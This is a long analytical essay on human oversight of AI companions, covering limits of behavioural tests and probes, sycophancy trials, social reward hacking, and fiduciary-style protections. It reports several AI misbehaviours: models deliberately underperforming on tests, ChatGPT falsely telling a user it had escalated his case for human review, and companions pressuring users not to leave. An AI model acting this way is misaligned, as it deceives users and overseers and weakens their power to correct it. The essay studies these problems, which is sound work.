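The user and her sister each sort the messages into two groups, but they sort them differently, and combining their distinctions gives four groups. The user can't tell supportive warmth from warmth that builds dependence, so if she approves of one, she also approves of the other. Likewise, if raters in preference training perceive only tone, their choices can't teach a model to prefer the supportive kind.

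Mahran then asks what a test can reveal about the distinctions a system draws. In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from the input. Suppose the user sends the app both warm messages. An app that registers only tone can answer each with something warm, and she will accept it. An app that registers all four kinds of message can give the same answers, so her test establishes that the app can tell warm from cool, but not whether it can also tell support from dependence.

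Mahran proves that this holds generally. Passing the test establishes a minimum set of distinctions that the system draws, but never a maximum. No other test that the same evaluator can grade would establish more about those distinctions.

When the sister helps with the grading, an app that registers only tone fails, because it has to give both warm messages the same reply and that reply can match only one of them. An app that passes must therefore be able to tell the messages apart. Her help raises the minimum ability that a pass demonstrates, but a failure still doesn't set an upper limit, because an app that can tell the messages apart could answer as if it couldn't.

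If the app's replies vary at random, it may also pass by luck. Suppose it can't tell the two warm messages apart and gives either one an outward reply with probability p. The probability of an inward reply is at most 1 − p, so its chance of matching both messages is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the sisters try each message five times, the chance that it passes every time is at most (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand.

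Suppose a company claims that its companion cannot manipulate anyone because it can't distinguish vulnerable users from others. Behavioural tests alone can't rule out this ability unless the company assumes that the model uses everything it can do when tested. Probes, which read a model's internal state, have a similar limit. Different readings for two inputs show that the model distinguishes them, but if the readings are the same, the model may still distinguish them unless the probe preserves all the information in the state it reads. Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes inputs that all the existing monitors confuse.

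The proofs rely on strong assumptions. They treat perception as all or nothing, although a real user may half notice that a message is possessive. They also assume that a system carries nothing over from one test to the next, but a companion with a memory does. The floor is guaranteed only if the evaluator tests every relevant input, which is impossible in practice. A system can also draw a distinction without using it well. For example, a program that merely copies its input passes the echo test. The theory shows that a system could hide distinctions, but not that any system would try to or would have enough information about its evaluator to succeed.

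The result also applies only to tests that leave the model unchanged. Mahran discusses an experiment where Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, then added random noise to their weights. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and test, which suggests the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' ability. A provider could use such a method on its own model, but someone using the model through an app could not.

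Mahran's limit holds at any capability gap, so it can't supply the threshold that premise 2 needs. It already applies to a clever user with a mediocre AI companion if she misses one distinction that matters. The limit can sometimes be overcome, because several inputs shown together count as a new input. A woman who can't tell the two kinds of warmth apart message by message may see the difference immediately if somebody shows her a month of messages side by side.

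### Whether a talking system could have concepts that people lack

A user can ask a friend to point out a distinction she has missed, but the friend can't help if no human has the concept. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a wholly foreign way of thinking.

Davidson associates a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so a wholly foreign scheme would be a language we could not translate at all. But to recognise noises as speech, we have to credit the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how we could do that without translating what they say. Relying on an intermediary doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian claims to be translating Plutonian. We would have to ask how we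 know that the Saturnian is translating, and whether we had understood the claim.

Davidson rejects the idea that a foreign scheme could be "largely true but not translatable." He argues that we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation, because to say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to state the condition in our own words.

Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", we conclude that he uses the word differently, because we assume that he can see the boat. Interpretation always needs this kind of charity, because we have to assume that speakers are right about most things before we can identify their mistakes. Any difference that remains could be one of belief or of concepts. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically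 different concepts from ours.

Davidson's argument counts against the idea that an AI companion could talk sensibly with a woman about her divorce for a year yet share none of her concepts. It is a much weaker objection to the companion with its unnamed category of evenings, because Davidson accepts that one language may have a term with no match in another, as long as most of the surrounding language can be translated. Even one such gap could mislead someone.

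His conclusion is also about what interpreters could judge, while an overseer wants to know what the system is really doing. The philosopher Thomas Nagel compared us with people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They would be wrong to conclude that no thoughts lay beyond theirs, because we can conceive of things that they can't. A review of a book by Nagel in The New York Review of Books makes a similar comparison between a dog, which cannot understand calculus, and people, who may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics.

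In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) reply to Davidson that we might recognise a system as sorting things intelligently even if none of our categories sort them the same way. Davidson's method also works only on things that have beliefs and desires, and an AI may have none. Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that looks for the cause of falling lifespans in a town and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high pressure. What these have in common might be something we have no category for. Even a system that writes fluent English could be using our words to express contents of its own. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) similarly argues that there could be alternative schemes of concepts even if every language can be translated.

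But Cappelen and Dever allow that we might still communicate with such a system. We might find a concept of ours that is close enough, or that covers part of what the system means. Or we might adopt its concept by giving it a name, perhaps "gloobish", and learning to use the word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) likewise proposes new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. But somebody has to notice a foreign concept before anyone can name it.

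### What models share with people and with each other

A language model is unlikely to be a wholly foreign mind. Developers train it to continue text that people wrote, which it can't do well without tracking the distinctions people make in writing, such as the difference between missing someone and resenting them. Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's argument to dispute the idea that these models build their own worlds, detached from shared human experience. But a model that learns human distinctions can also learn others. Later training that rewards long conversations could teach it which phrases keep people talking, even if nobody has described the pattern.

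According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design or when one learns from pictures and another from text. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, and researchers compare two models by checking whether they place the same items close together. If Huh and colleagues are right, more capable systems might have less alien concepts, contrary to what premise 2 suggests.

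The evidence for convergence is mixed. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the scores with those expected by chance. After the correction, overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the way the correction handled the models' many layers could have removed the overall trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

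Others disagree about what the similarities mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including convergence with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from such similarities, some of which may be spurious.

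The best-supported finding is that different systems represent many of the same concepts as close to each other, which is somewhat reassuring. If this extends to emotional life, a chatbot would put grief near loneliness, as most people do. But this again shows only that two systems share some structure. The more capable one may also have structure that the other lacks.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

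Chess is a cleaner test than language because a program can learn it without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. The demands of a task can apparently lead people and machines to some of the same concepts.

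In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero used and human players did not. They searched for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions.

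Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that called for three or four of the concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no names or explanations, and tested them on new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
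| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. One concept involved giving up the queen for a long-term advantage, which human players learn to avoid. A grandmaster called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". The elements were mostly familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in new ways.

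This is the best evidence that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but the study is small. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the training may simply have prompted players to look for odd moves. The filter for teachability also removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Many of those were probably already known or useful in only one position, but the experiment can't show that people could learn the concepts it excluded.

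The result doesn't transfer easily to private life. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and chess has exact rules and a clear winner. A lonely man has no comparable training in noticing how an AI companion influences him, and nobody can give him practice puzzles with known answers.

### Judging effects without understanding the mind

He may not need to learn the companion's concepts, though, if he can judge how the companion affects him. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they rely on many experts whose reasoning they cannot assess. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, a superhuman chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Someone who knows the rules can check the moves without understanding how the program found them.

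A chatbot also has a narrower range of action than the humans in Conitzer's memoirs. It affects its user mainly through words she can read, and the results appear in her life, which people have many concepts for describing. If she has stopped sleeping or no longer sees her brother, she can tell that something is wrong without a theory of the chatbot's mind. Actions that nobody could describe are probably less likely here than in physics or engineering.

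A person can know that something is wrong without knowing the cause. An ant in the second memoir could presumably perceive that an anteater was eating its nestmates, but the humans who then ran up and speared the anteater would look like rescuers. A companion app that made a man lonelier and then comforted him could look like a rescuer too. People understand this behavior, since human partners sometimes do it, but he would have to recognize that the app comforting him had also made him lonelier. To do that, he would need to compare his life now with something else, perhaps the months before he installed the app or the lives of people who never did.

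Mahran's theory suggests where to look for one. A system that controls one source of evidence, such as its own messages, can use it to mislead an overseer only about differences that no other source reveals. This holds only if the overseer compares the sources and the system leaves the others undisturbed. The companion's opinion that he has become more sociable is therefore weak evidence, and his phone's record of calls to friends is much better, as long as the companion can't alter it.

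Judging a companion by its effects works best for harms that appear within weeks and leave evidence outside the conversation. For these harms, premise 2 looks too strong, even if the companion is far more capable than its user. The premise is more plausible for advice whose results come late or can't be compared with anything, such as advice to leave a husband. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust a bad adviser because they were shown the correct answers, which someone deciding whether to divorce doesn't have.

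People also have to judge a companion's effects against some standard, and the companion may change that standard. A woman might decide in January that if she sees her friends less by summer, the companion has harmed her. But if by June it has persuaded her that her friends were never good for her, she may count seeing them less as an improvement.

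## How attachment changes the judgement of the person overseeing

A woman who has come to see the loss of her friends as an improvement can't use her satisfaction to judge her AI companion. Premise 3 is that intimate settings generally have this problem, because the user does most of the evaluating and the relationship changes the user's judgement.

### A standard that moves with the measurement

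Kirk and colleagues explain how a relationship with an AI system could change a user's judgement of it. Developers who want a system to serve people need to know what those people want (the reward function) and get feedback on whether the system provides it (the reward signal). Researchers have usually assumed that people's wants are stable and don't depend on the system. But a user may feel close to a system that remembers her and seems irreplaceable. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, and they may also feel indebted to that person or want to please them. The relationship can therefore change both what the user wants and how well she thinks she is getting it.

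Suppose that in January a woman wants company four evenings a week and sees her friends on four. By June she sees them once a week, three evenings short of what she wanted in January. But her companion app has agreed with every complaint she made about her friends, and she now wants company on only two evenings. She has also started to count one evening with the app as company. By her own count she gets exactly what she wants, and she gives the app five stars. She doesn't notice a shortfall because both her standard and her way of counting have changed. With only the lower standard, she would still find herself one evening short, and with only the new way of counting, two.

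If the company then trains the app on ratings like hers, the app will learn to do more of the same. Kirk and colleagues call this social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its objective by doing something its developers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system gets good ratings or longer conversations by changing what a person wants and perceives, in ways that harm them in the long term. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, since people can at least learn to recognise deliberate deception.

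However, good relationships change people too. A friend who talks a man out of drinking has changed what he wants, and he may be grateful. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. They suggest helping users recognise patterns they would not endorse on reflection. This may work if somebody points out a pattern early, but by June the woman would be judging it by preferences that the app had helped to form.

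### Flattery in controlled trials

The mechanism was mostly theoretical when Kirk and colleagues described it, but researchers have since tested parts of it in trials of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong every time, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

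The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight turns, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought the chatbot's answers were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

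Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply that they believed came from either a person or an AI. They trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A label that reminds users they are talking to AI might therefore make them trust it less without protecting their judgement.

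Cheng and colleagues did not compare against a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have made people doubt themselves. The participants also had no relationship with the chatbot, so the experiment shows how a few minutes of flattery can affect people who aren't attached to it.

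In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent no less time with others, and felt about as well understood by them.

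People rated their social lives lower although they saw other people just as much, which is roughly what a shift in standards would look like. Participants felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering chatbot, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. The study's analysis linked the drop in social satisfaction to this narrower gap. The effect is small, though, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on participants' intellectual humility and didn't make them significantly more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so a companion that remembers its user might have a stronger effect.

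Flattery may also keep other potential overseers, such as a sister who would object to the chatbot's advice, from hearing about it. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would need more effort to understand them. They also felt less need to discuss the matter further.

Giving users a choice of styles doesn't solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Still, nearly half preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so many people either resist flattery or don't enjoy it.

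### Trials of prolonged use

Trials that follow people through weeks of ordinary chatbot use have given mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial from 2025, participants became slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with real people and became more emotionally dependent on chatbots. Everyone used a chatbot, so the changes in loneliness and socialising could have come from something else, such as the holidays. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) adds that the conditions the researchers assigned made no significant difference, while people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more.

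*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison. For three weeks, some participants spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot while others played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

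*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites one study in which AI companions reduced loneliness, but also a randomised trial in which they took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups.

These trials are a good reason to doubt that a few weeks with a chatbot harms most people. But they mainly measured loneliness and social life, and a user could become a worse judge of the chatbot without becoming lonelier. To test premise 3 directly, researchers could ask users and strangers to rate the same transcripts at the start and again after several months. If attachment distorts judgement, the users' ratings should drift away from the strangers'.

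### Judgement in real conversations

The largest study of real use is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for disempowerment, by which they mean that a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They separately examined conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down.

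| Kind of distortion | Example | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user asks whether a partner is a bad person and adopts the verdict | Above average | Well below average |
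| Action | The user sends a break-up message that Claude wrote | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% about software. The risk is therefore concentrated in the kinds of conversation people have in intimate settings.

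Claude more often confirmed what users already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" in capitals, and seldom invented the false beliefs itself. Users rarely pushed back, and they built on each confirmation and came back for another.

The approval ratings bear most directly on premise 3. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them, even when the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of this. Users can't regret a false belief while they still hold it, so their ratings are least useful for detecting the kind of harm that Brooks, a ChatGPT user whose case became well known, suffered in 2025.

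Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs that the harm had occurred were more common when the user was more attached. Attachment and a habit of treating Claude as an authority had the strongest links with actual harm. These are only correlations, and attached users may be more likely to return and tell Claude what happened, which would make harm to them easier to see.

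Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the usual training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, which predicts what people will approve of, to pick the best. Choosing answers this way didn't much change how often they were disempowering.

Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. People began to use Claude more for personal matters, but the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling. Fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about obvious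 mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so troubling personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

The data also cover only one company's product, the classifiers sometimes make mistakes, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they couldn't follow a relationship over months. That is a serious gap if unhealthy attachments to general chatbots develop gradually and their early signs are hard to spot, as Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*. The Carnegie Mellon researchers Lindahl describes have so little access to private conversations that they are studying court documents instead.

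### Flattery that reached the provider's tests

A provider can correct for a user's distorted judgement only if it measures something besides the user's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users excessively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model fawned even when nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to agree. Simon Willison, a software developer, told Fortune (2025) that people might base important life decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good.

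OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company later admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't explicitly tested for it before the release. In this case the users were the better overseers, since they noticed the flattery and complained. But the change was sudden, obvious and affected everyone at once, so users could compare the new version with the old one and share their experiences with each other. A user whose companion becomes slightly more agreeable each month can't make these comparisons.

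The withdrawal also didn't end flattery. OpenAI went back to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Ibrahim and colleagues later used in their trials. To make its answers neutral, they had to remove any remaining validation in a second step. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery, because it brings users back, and that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards it.

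### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, had his crisis in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical formula of enormous potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. It also encouraged him to warn government agencies about security flaws and to build a tractor beam. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune's Chinese edition (*“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*) that the conversation ran to a million words over 300 hours. The delusion lasted about three weeks, although Brooks had no history of mental illness.

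He stopped believing in the formula with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had taken no part in the earlier conversation, which may have mattered more than its capability. For three weeks, nearly all his evidence about the formula had come from ChatGPT, which was praising it. Gemini was a source that ChatGPT had not influenced, as a friend might have been.

Brooks then asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole conversation with Brooks's permission, describes the exchange in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When Brooks doubted this, it said that it had flagged the conversation itself, and a few hours later that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to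 Adler that ChatGPT can't send conversations for review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged them.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Knowledge and power are among the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Brooks had regained the knowledge and understood very well what was wrong, but he still had no power to change anything except his own use of the product.

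Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had worked with the MIT Media Lab on classifiers that could have helped, and had made them public. They look for signs of emotional reliance and harmful validation in ChatGPT's messages. Adler later ran some of them on the transcripts. In one sample of 200 messages, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Futurism notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers itself.

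These figures suggest that software could have spotted the problem when Brooks could not. They don't show how often the classifiers would flag harmless conversations, which a provider would need to know before acting on the flags. But the flattery was not subtle, and oversight seems to have failed because the only person watching was Brooks, who believed it.

Other cases share some features of Brooks's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every one, the chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship and had misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. Because the study selected people who reported harm, it can't show how common such conversations are or how many other users saw the same claims and dismissed them.

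### Companions that resist being left

If the user is the main overseer, her strongest power is to leave. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI at about ages 18 to 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. When one woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. Another, who had decided to delete her app after an exam, said the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything. A man who wanted to quit a companion platform went back because its animated characters seemed so alive.

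Most of the pressure was less dramatic. Companions ended nearly every message with a question, asked for reassurance or said that they would always be there. One participant told ChatGPT, which he treated as a girlfriend, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to comfort it. Another participant's companion blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, then had to pay for more.

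Chen and Hiniker interpret these as designs that exploit people's impulse to look after relationships. The company has an obvious interest in arguments that end at a paywall. The suicide threat is harder to interpret, because another user had based that character on someone in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from an attempt to keep a customer. Whatever the reason for the threat, the woman said she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

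Interviews with 16 people, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, can't show how common any of this is. The pressure also didn't always work, since six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study. But the interviews do show how a user's power to act can weaken along with her judgement. She can still delete her companion, but doing so takes the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, and she needs it while the companion is begging her to stay.

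Users can also feel responsible for a companion that doesn't beg. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. He knew she was a program, but felt her existence depended on him. Other users have described guilt and shame at deleting a companion or leaving it idle. The paper suggests that designers could give such relationships a happier ending, as the makers of some Tamagotchis did. These electronic pets of the 1990s could grow up, find a partner and move away instead of dying.

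Users' attachment can also make it harder for the provider to remove a system. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users after many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of those who wanted to keep it may have preferred how it wrote, and others had come to depend on it emotionally. A provider can't easily tell these groups apart by counting complaints. If it keeps a flattering model because attached users ask for it, it is basing its decision partly on judgement that attachment has altered.

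Yet the attached users may be right that removal will hurt them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists vulnerability to a product's closure as a harmful trait, and Kirk and colleagues cite users who grieved when companion services shut down. A provider that finds a model is bad for people who love it may therefore do some harm whether it keeps or withdraws the model, a choice that would have been easier before they became attached.

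### Whether capability is the cause

ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, is a useful test because it had almost no capability. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but she still wanted to be alone with it and asked him to leave the room. This removed the only other overseer, who also understood the program better than anyone.

The story is an anecdote, and she might have wanted the same privacy to write in a diary. Nothing suggests that ELIZA harmed her or that she judged it badly. Nobody had trained it on her approval, and no company earned money if she kept typing. Attachment can remove an overseer without causing harm. Harm usually also requires the system to have some tendency to exploit the attachment, whether from its training, its design or its role.

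Romance fraud shows that people with a motive and ordinary human abilities can deceive someone who is attached to them. According to figures that Kirk and colleagues cite, people in the UK reported losing £94.7 million to it in a single year. The fraudsters were good at seeming to care, and their victims' feelings made it harder to notice inconsistencies that a stranger might have seen at once.

The trials of sycophancy support the same conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues ran all their chatbots on the same version of GPT-4o, changing only its instructions and how they processed its answers. The underlying capability was constant, so the differences in how people felt about their friends must have come from how the chatbots used it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as its predecessor, which suggests that a newer model can also be less flattering.

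Premise 3 is therefore a problem with or without premises 1 and 2. It probably affects most users only slightly and a small minority severely. The experimental evidence is stronger for flattery than for attachment, where researchers mostly have correlations, interviews and individual cases. But if attachment and incentives can defeat oversight at today's level of capability, it makes sense to act before the gap reaches some threshold, and to examine what a system's training rewards before assessing how capable it is.

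A wider capability gap could still make oversight harder. Current flattery is often crude enough for a classifier or a sister to recognise. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that systems with detailed knowledge of a user may make her feel understood without obvious flattery. If such a system also steered her, it would leave fewer signs for her or anyone else to find.

Systems that carry out tasks may add a different kind of dependence. Kirk and colleagues expect people to rely more deeply on an assistant as it takes over more of their lives. If someone's companion also manages her calendar, messages and bank account, deleting it would mean losing that help as well as a confidant. The companion could also influence the outside evidence she needs to judge it, for example by showing her some friends' messages before others.

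The same abilities could help her. A system with a good memory might notice that she hasn't mentioned her brother since March. It could suggest that she call him, or become a little more attentive on the evenings when she used to see him. Which it did would depend largely on what its training had rewarded.

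## How unequal human relationships are kept safe, and whether AI can be trusted the same way

Most patients can't tell a good surgeon from a bad one, and they can't monitor the operation while under anaesthetic. They still let surgeons operate on them, usually with good reason. Premise 4 is that an interaction between unequal parties is safe only if the weaker party, or someone on their side, can evaluate the stronger. Surgery seems to meet this condition, because examiners and colleagues can judge a surgeon when the patient can't. But some protections for patients, clients and children work even if nobody can judge the stronger party's skill or reasoning.

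### What protects people who can't judge an expert

| Protection | Example | What somebody has to judge | With an AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | A trustee may not profit from a child's property | Whether the trustee's interests conflicted with the child's | Could be built, for the provider |
| Licensing | A medical board examines doctors | The doctor's competence | Could be built, in a weaker form |
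| Liability | A patient sues over an operation | Whether carelessness caused the harm | Carries over to the provider, with gaps |
| Second opinion | Another doctor reads the scan | The first doctor's conclusion | Carries over if the second adviser is independent |
| Reputation | Former clients warn others about a lawyer | Results across many clients | Mostly fails |
| Ban on certain intimacies | A therapist may not sleep with a client | Whether it happened | Could be built |
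| Shared nature | A nurse knows what pain is like | Very little, since people take it for granted | Fails |
| Chance to leave | A client finds another accountant | Whether the client would be better off elsewhere | Carries over, but attachment weakens it |

Licensing, liability and second opinions depend on peers. A medical board can examine surgeons because surgeons sit on it, and a court can decide whether an operation was careless because other surgeons testify. If an AI system had no peers, these protections would be much weaker, so premise 4 is roughly right about them.

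The duty of loyalty works differently, because a court can enforce it without proof of cheating. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. Nobody showed that he had cheated, and the child couldn't have had the lease anyway. The court still made him give up the lease and the profits, because a trustee who could gain from a landlord's refusal might not try very hard to prevent one. Anyone could see who ended up with the lease, but a child could never know how hard the trustee had tried, and a court could hardly find out.

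A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interests. The rule in *Keech* suggests that premise 4 is too strict. It can be enough for someone to check that the stronger party would gain little by harming the weaker one, or has no opportunity to. But the judges knew that money tempts trustees. Nobody knows with the same confidence what might tempt an AI system, so rules of this kind are better suited to the company that runs it than to the system itself.

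The philosopher Annette Baier explains why close relationships can't depend on evaluation alone. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she describes trust as letting other people look after something we care about, which gives them the power to harm it, and relying on their good will to keep them from doing so. Parents who leave a baby with a sitter have to let the sitter make some decisions, because checking every one would defeat the purpose of having a sitter. Baier also distinguishes trust from mere reliance, which can't be betrayed. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily habits, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he slept in.

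Baier proposes a test for whether a trusting relationship is morally sound. Roughly, the relationship should survive each side learning what the other relies on to keep it going. A patient who learns that her doctor works partly for the money will probably keep seeing him. She might feel differently about a companion app if she learned that its maker was counting on her to stay lonely. She can apply this test without understanding the model, though she needs honest information about what the company rewards. She should also apply it early, because she may forgive almost anything once she is attached.

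### Building the same protections around an AI companion

Even if a program can't owe a duty of loyalty, the company that makes it can. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the makers of companions have stronger obligations than ordinary fiduciaries. A doctor takes responsibility for a patient who is already ill, but a companion's designers help to create the user's vulnerability, for instance by giving the companion a memory and a warm personality. A disclaimer doesn't release them from these obligations, just as a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's confidence can't escape the resulting obligations by pointing to a line in the contract.

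Proposed laws would usually require less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on the US Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. The advocacy group points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests now. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a mandatory risk assessment would probably have caught this problem before release. That seems plausible, since anyone can pose as a teenager in crisis and see whether a hotline number appears.

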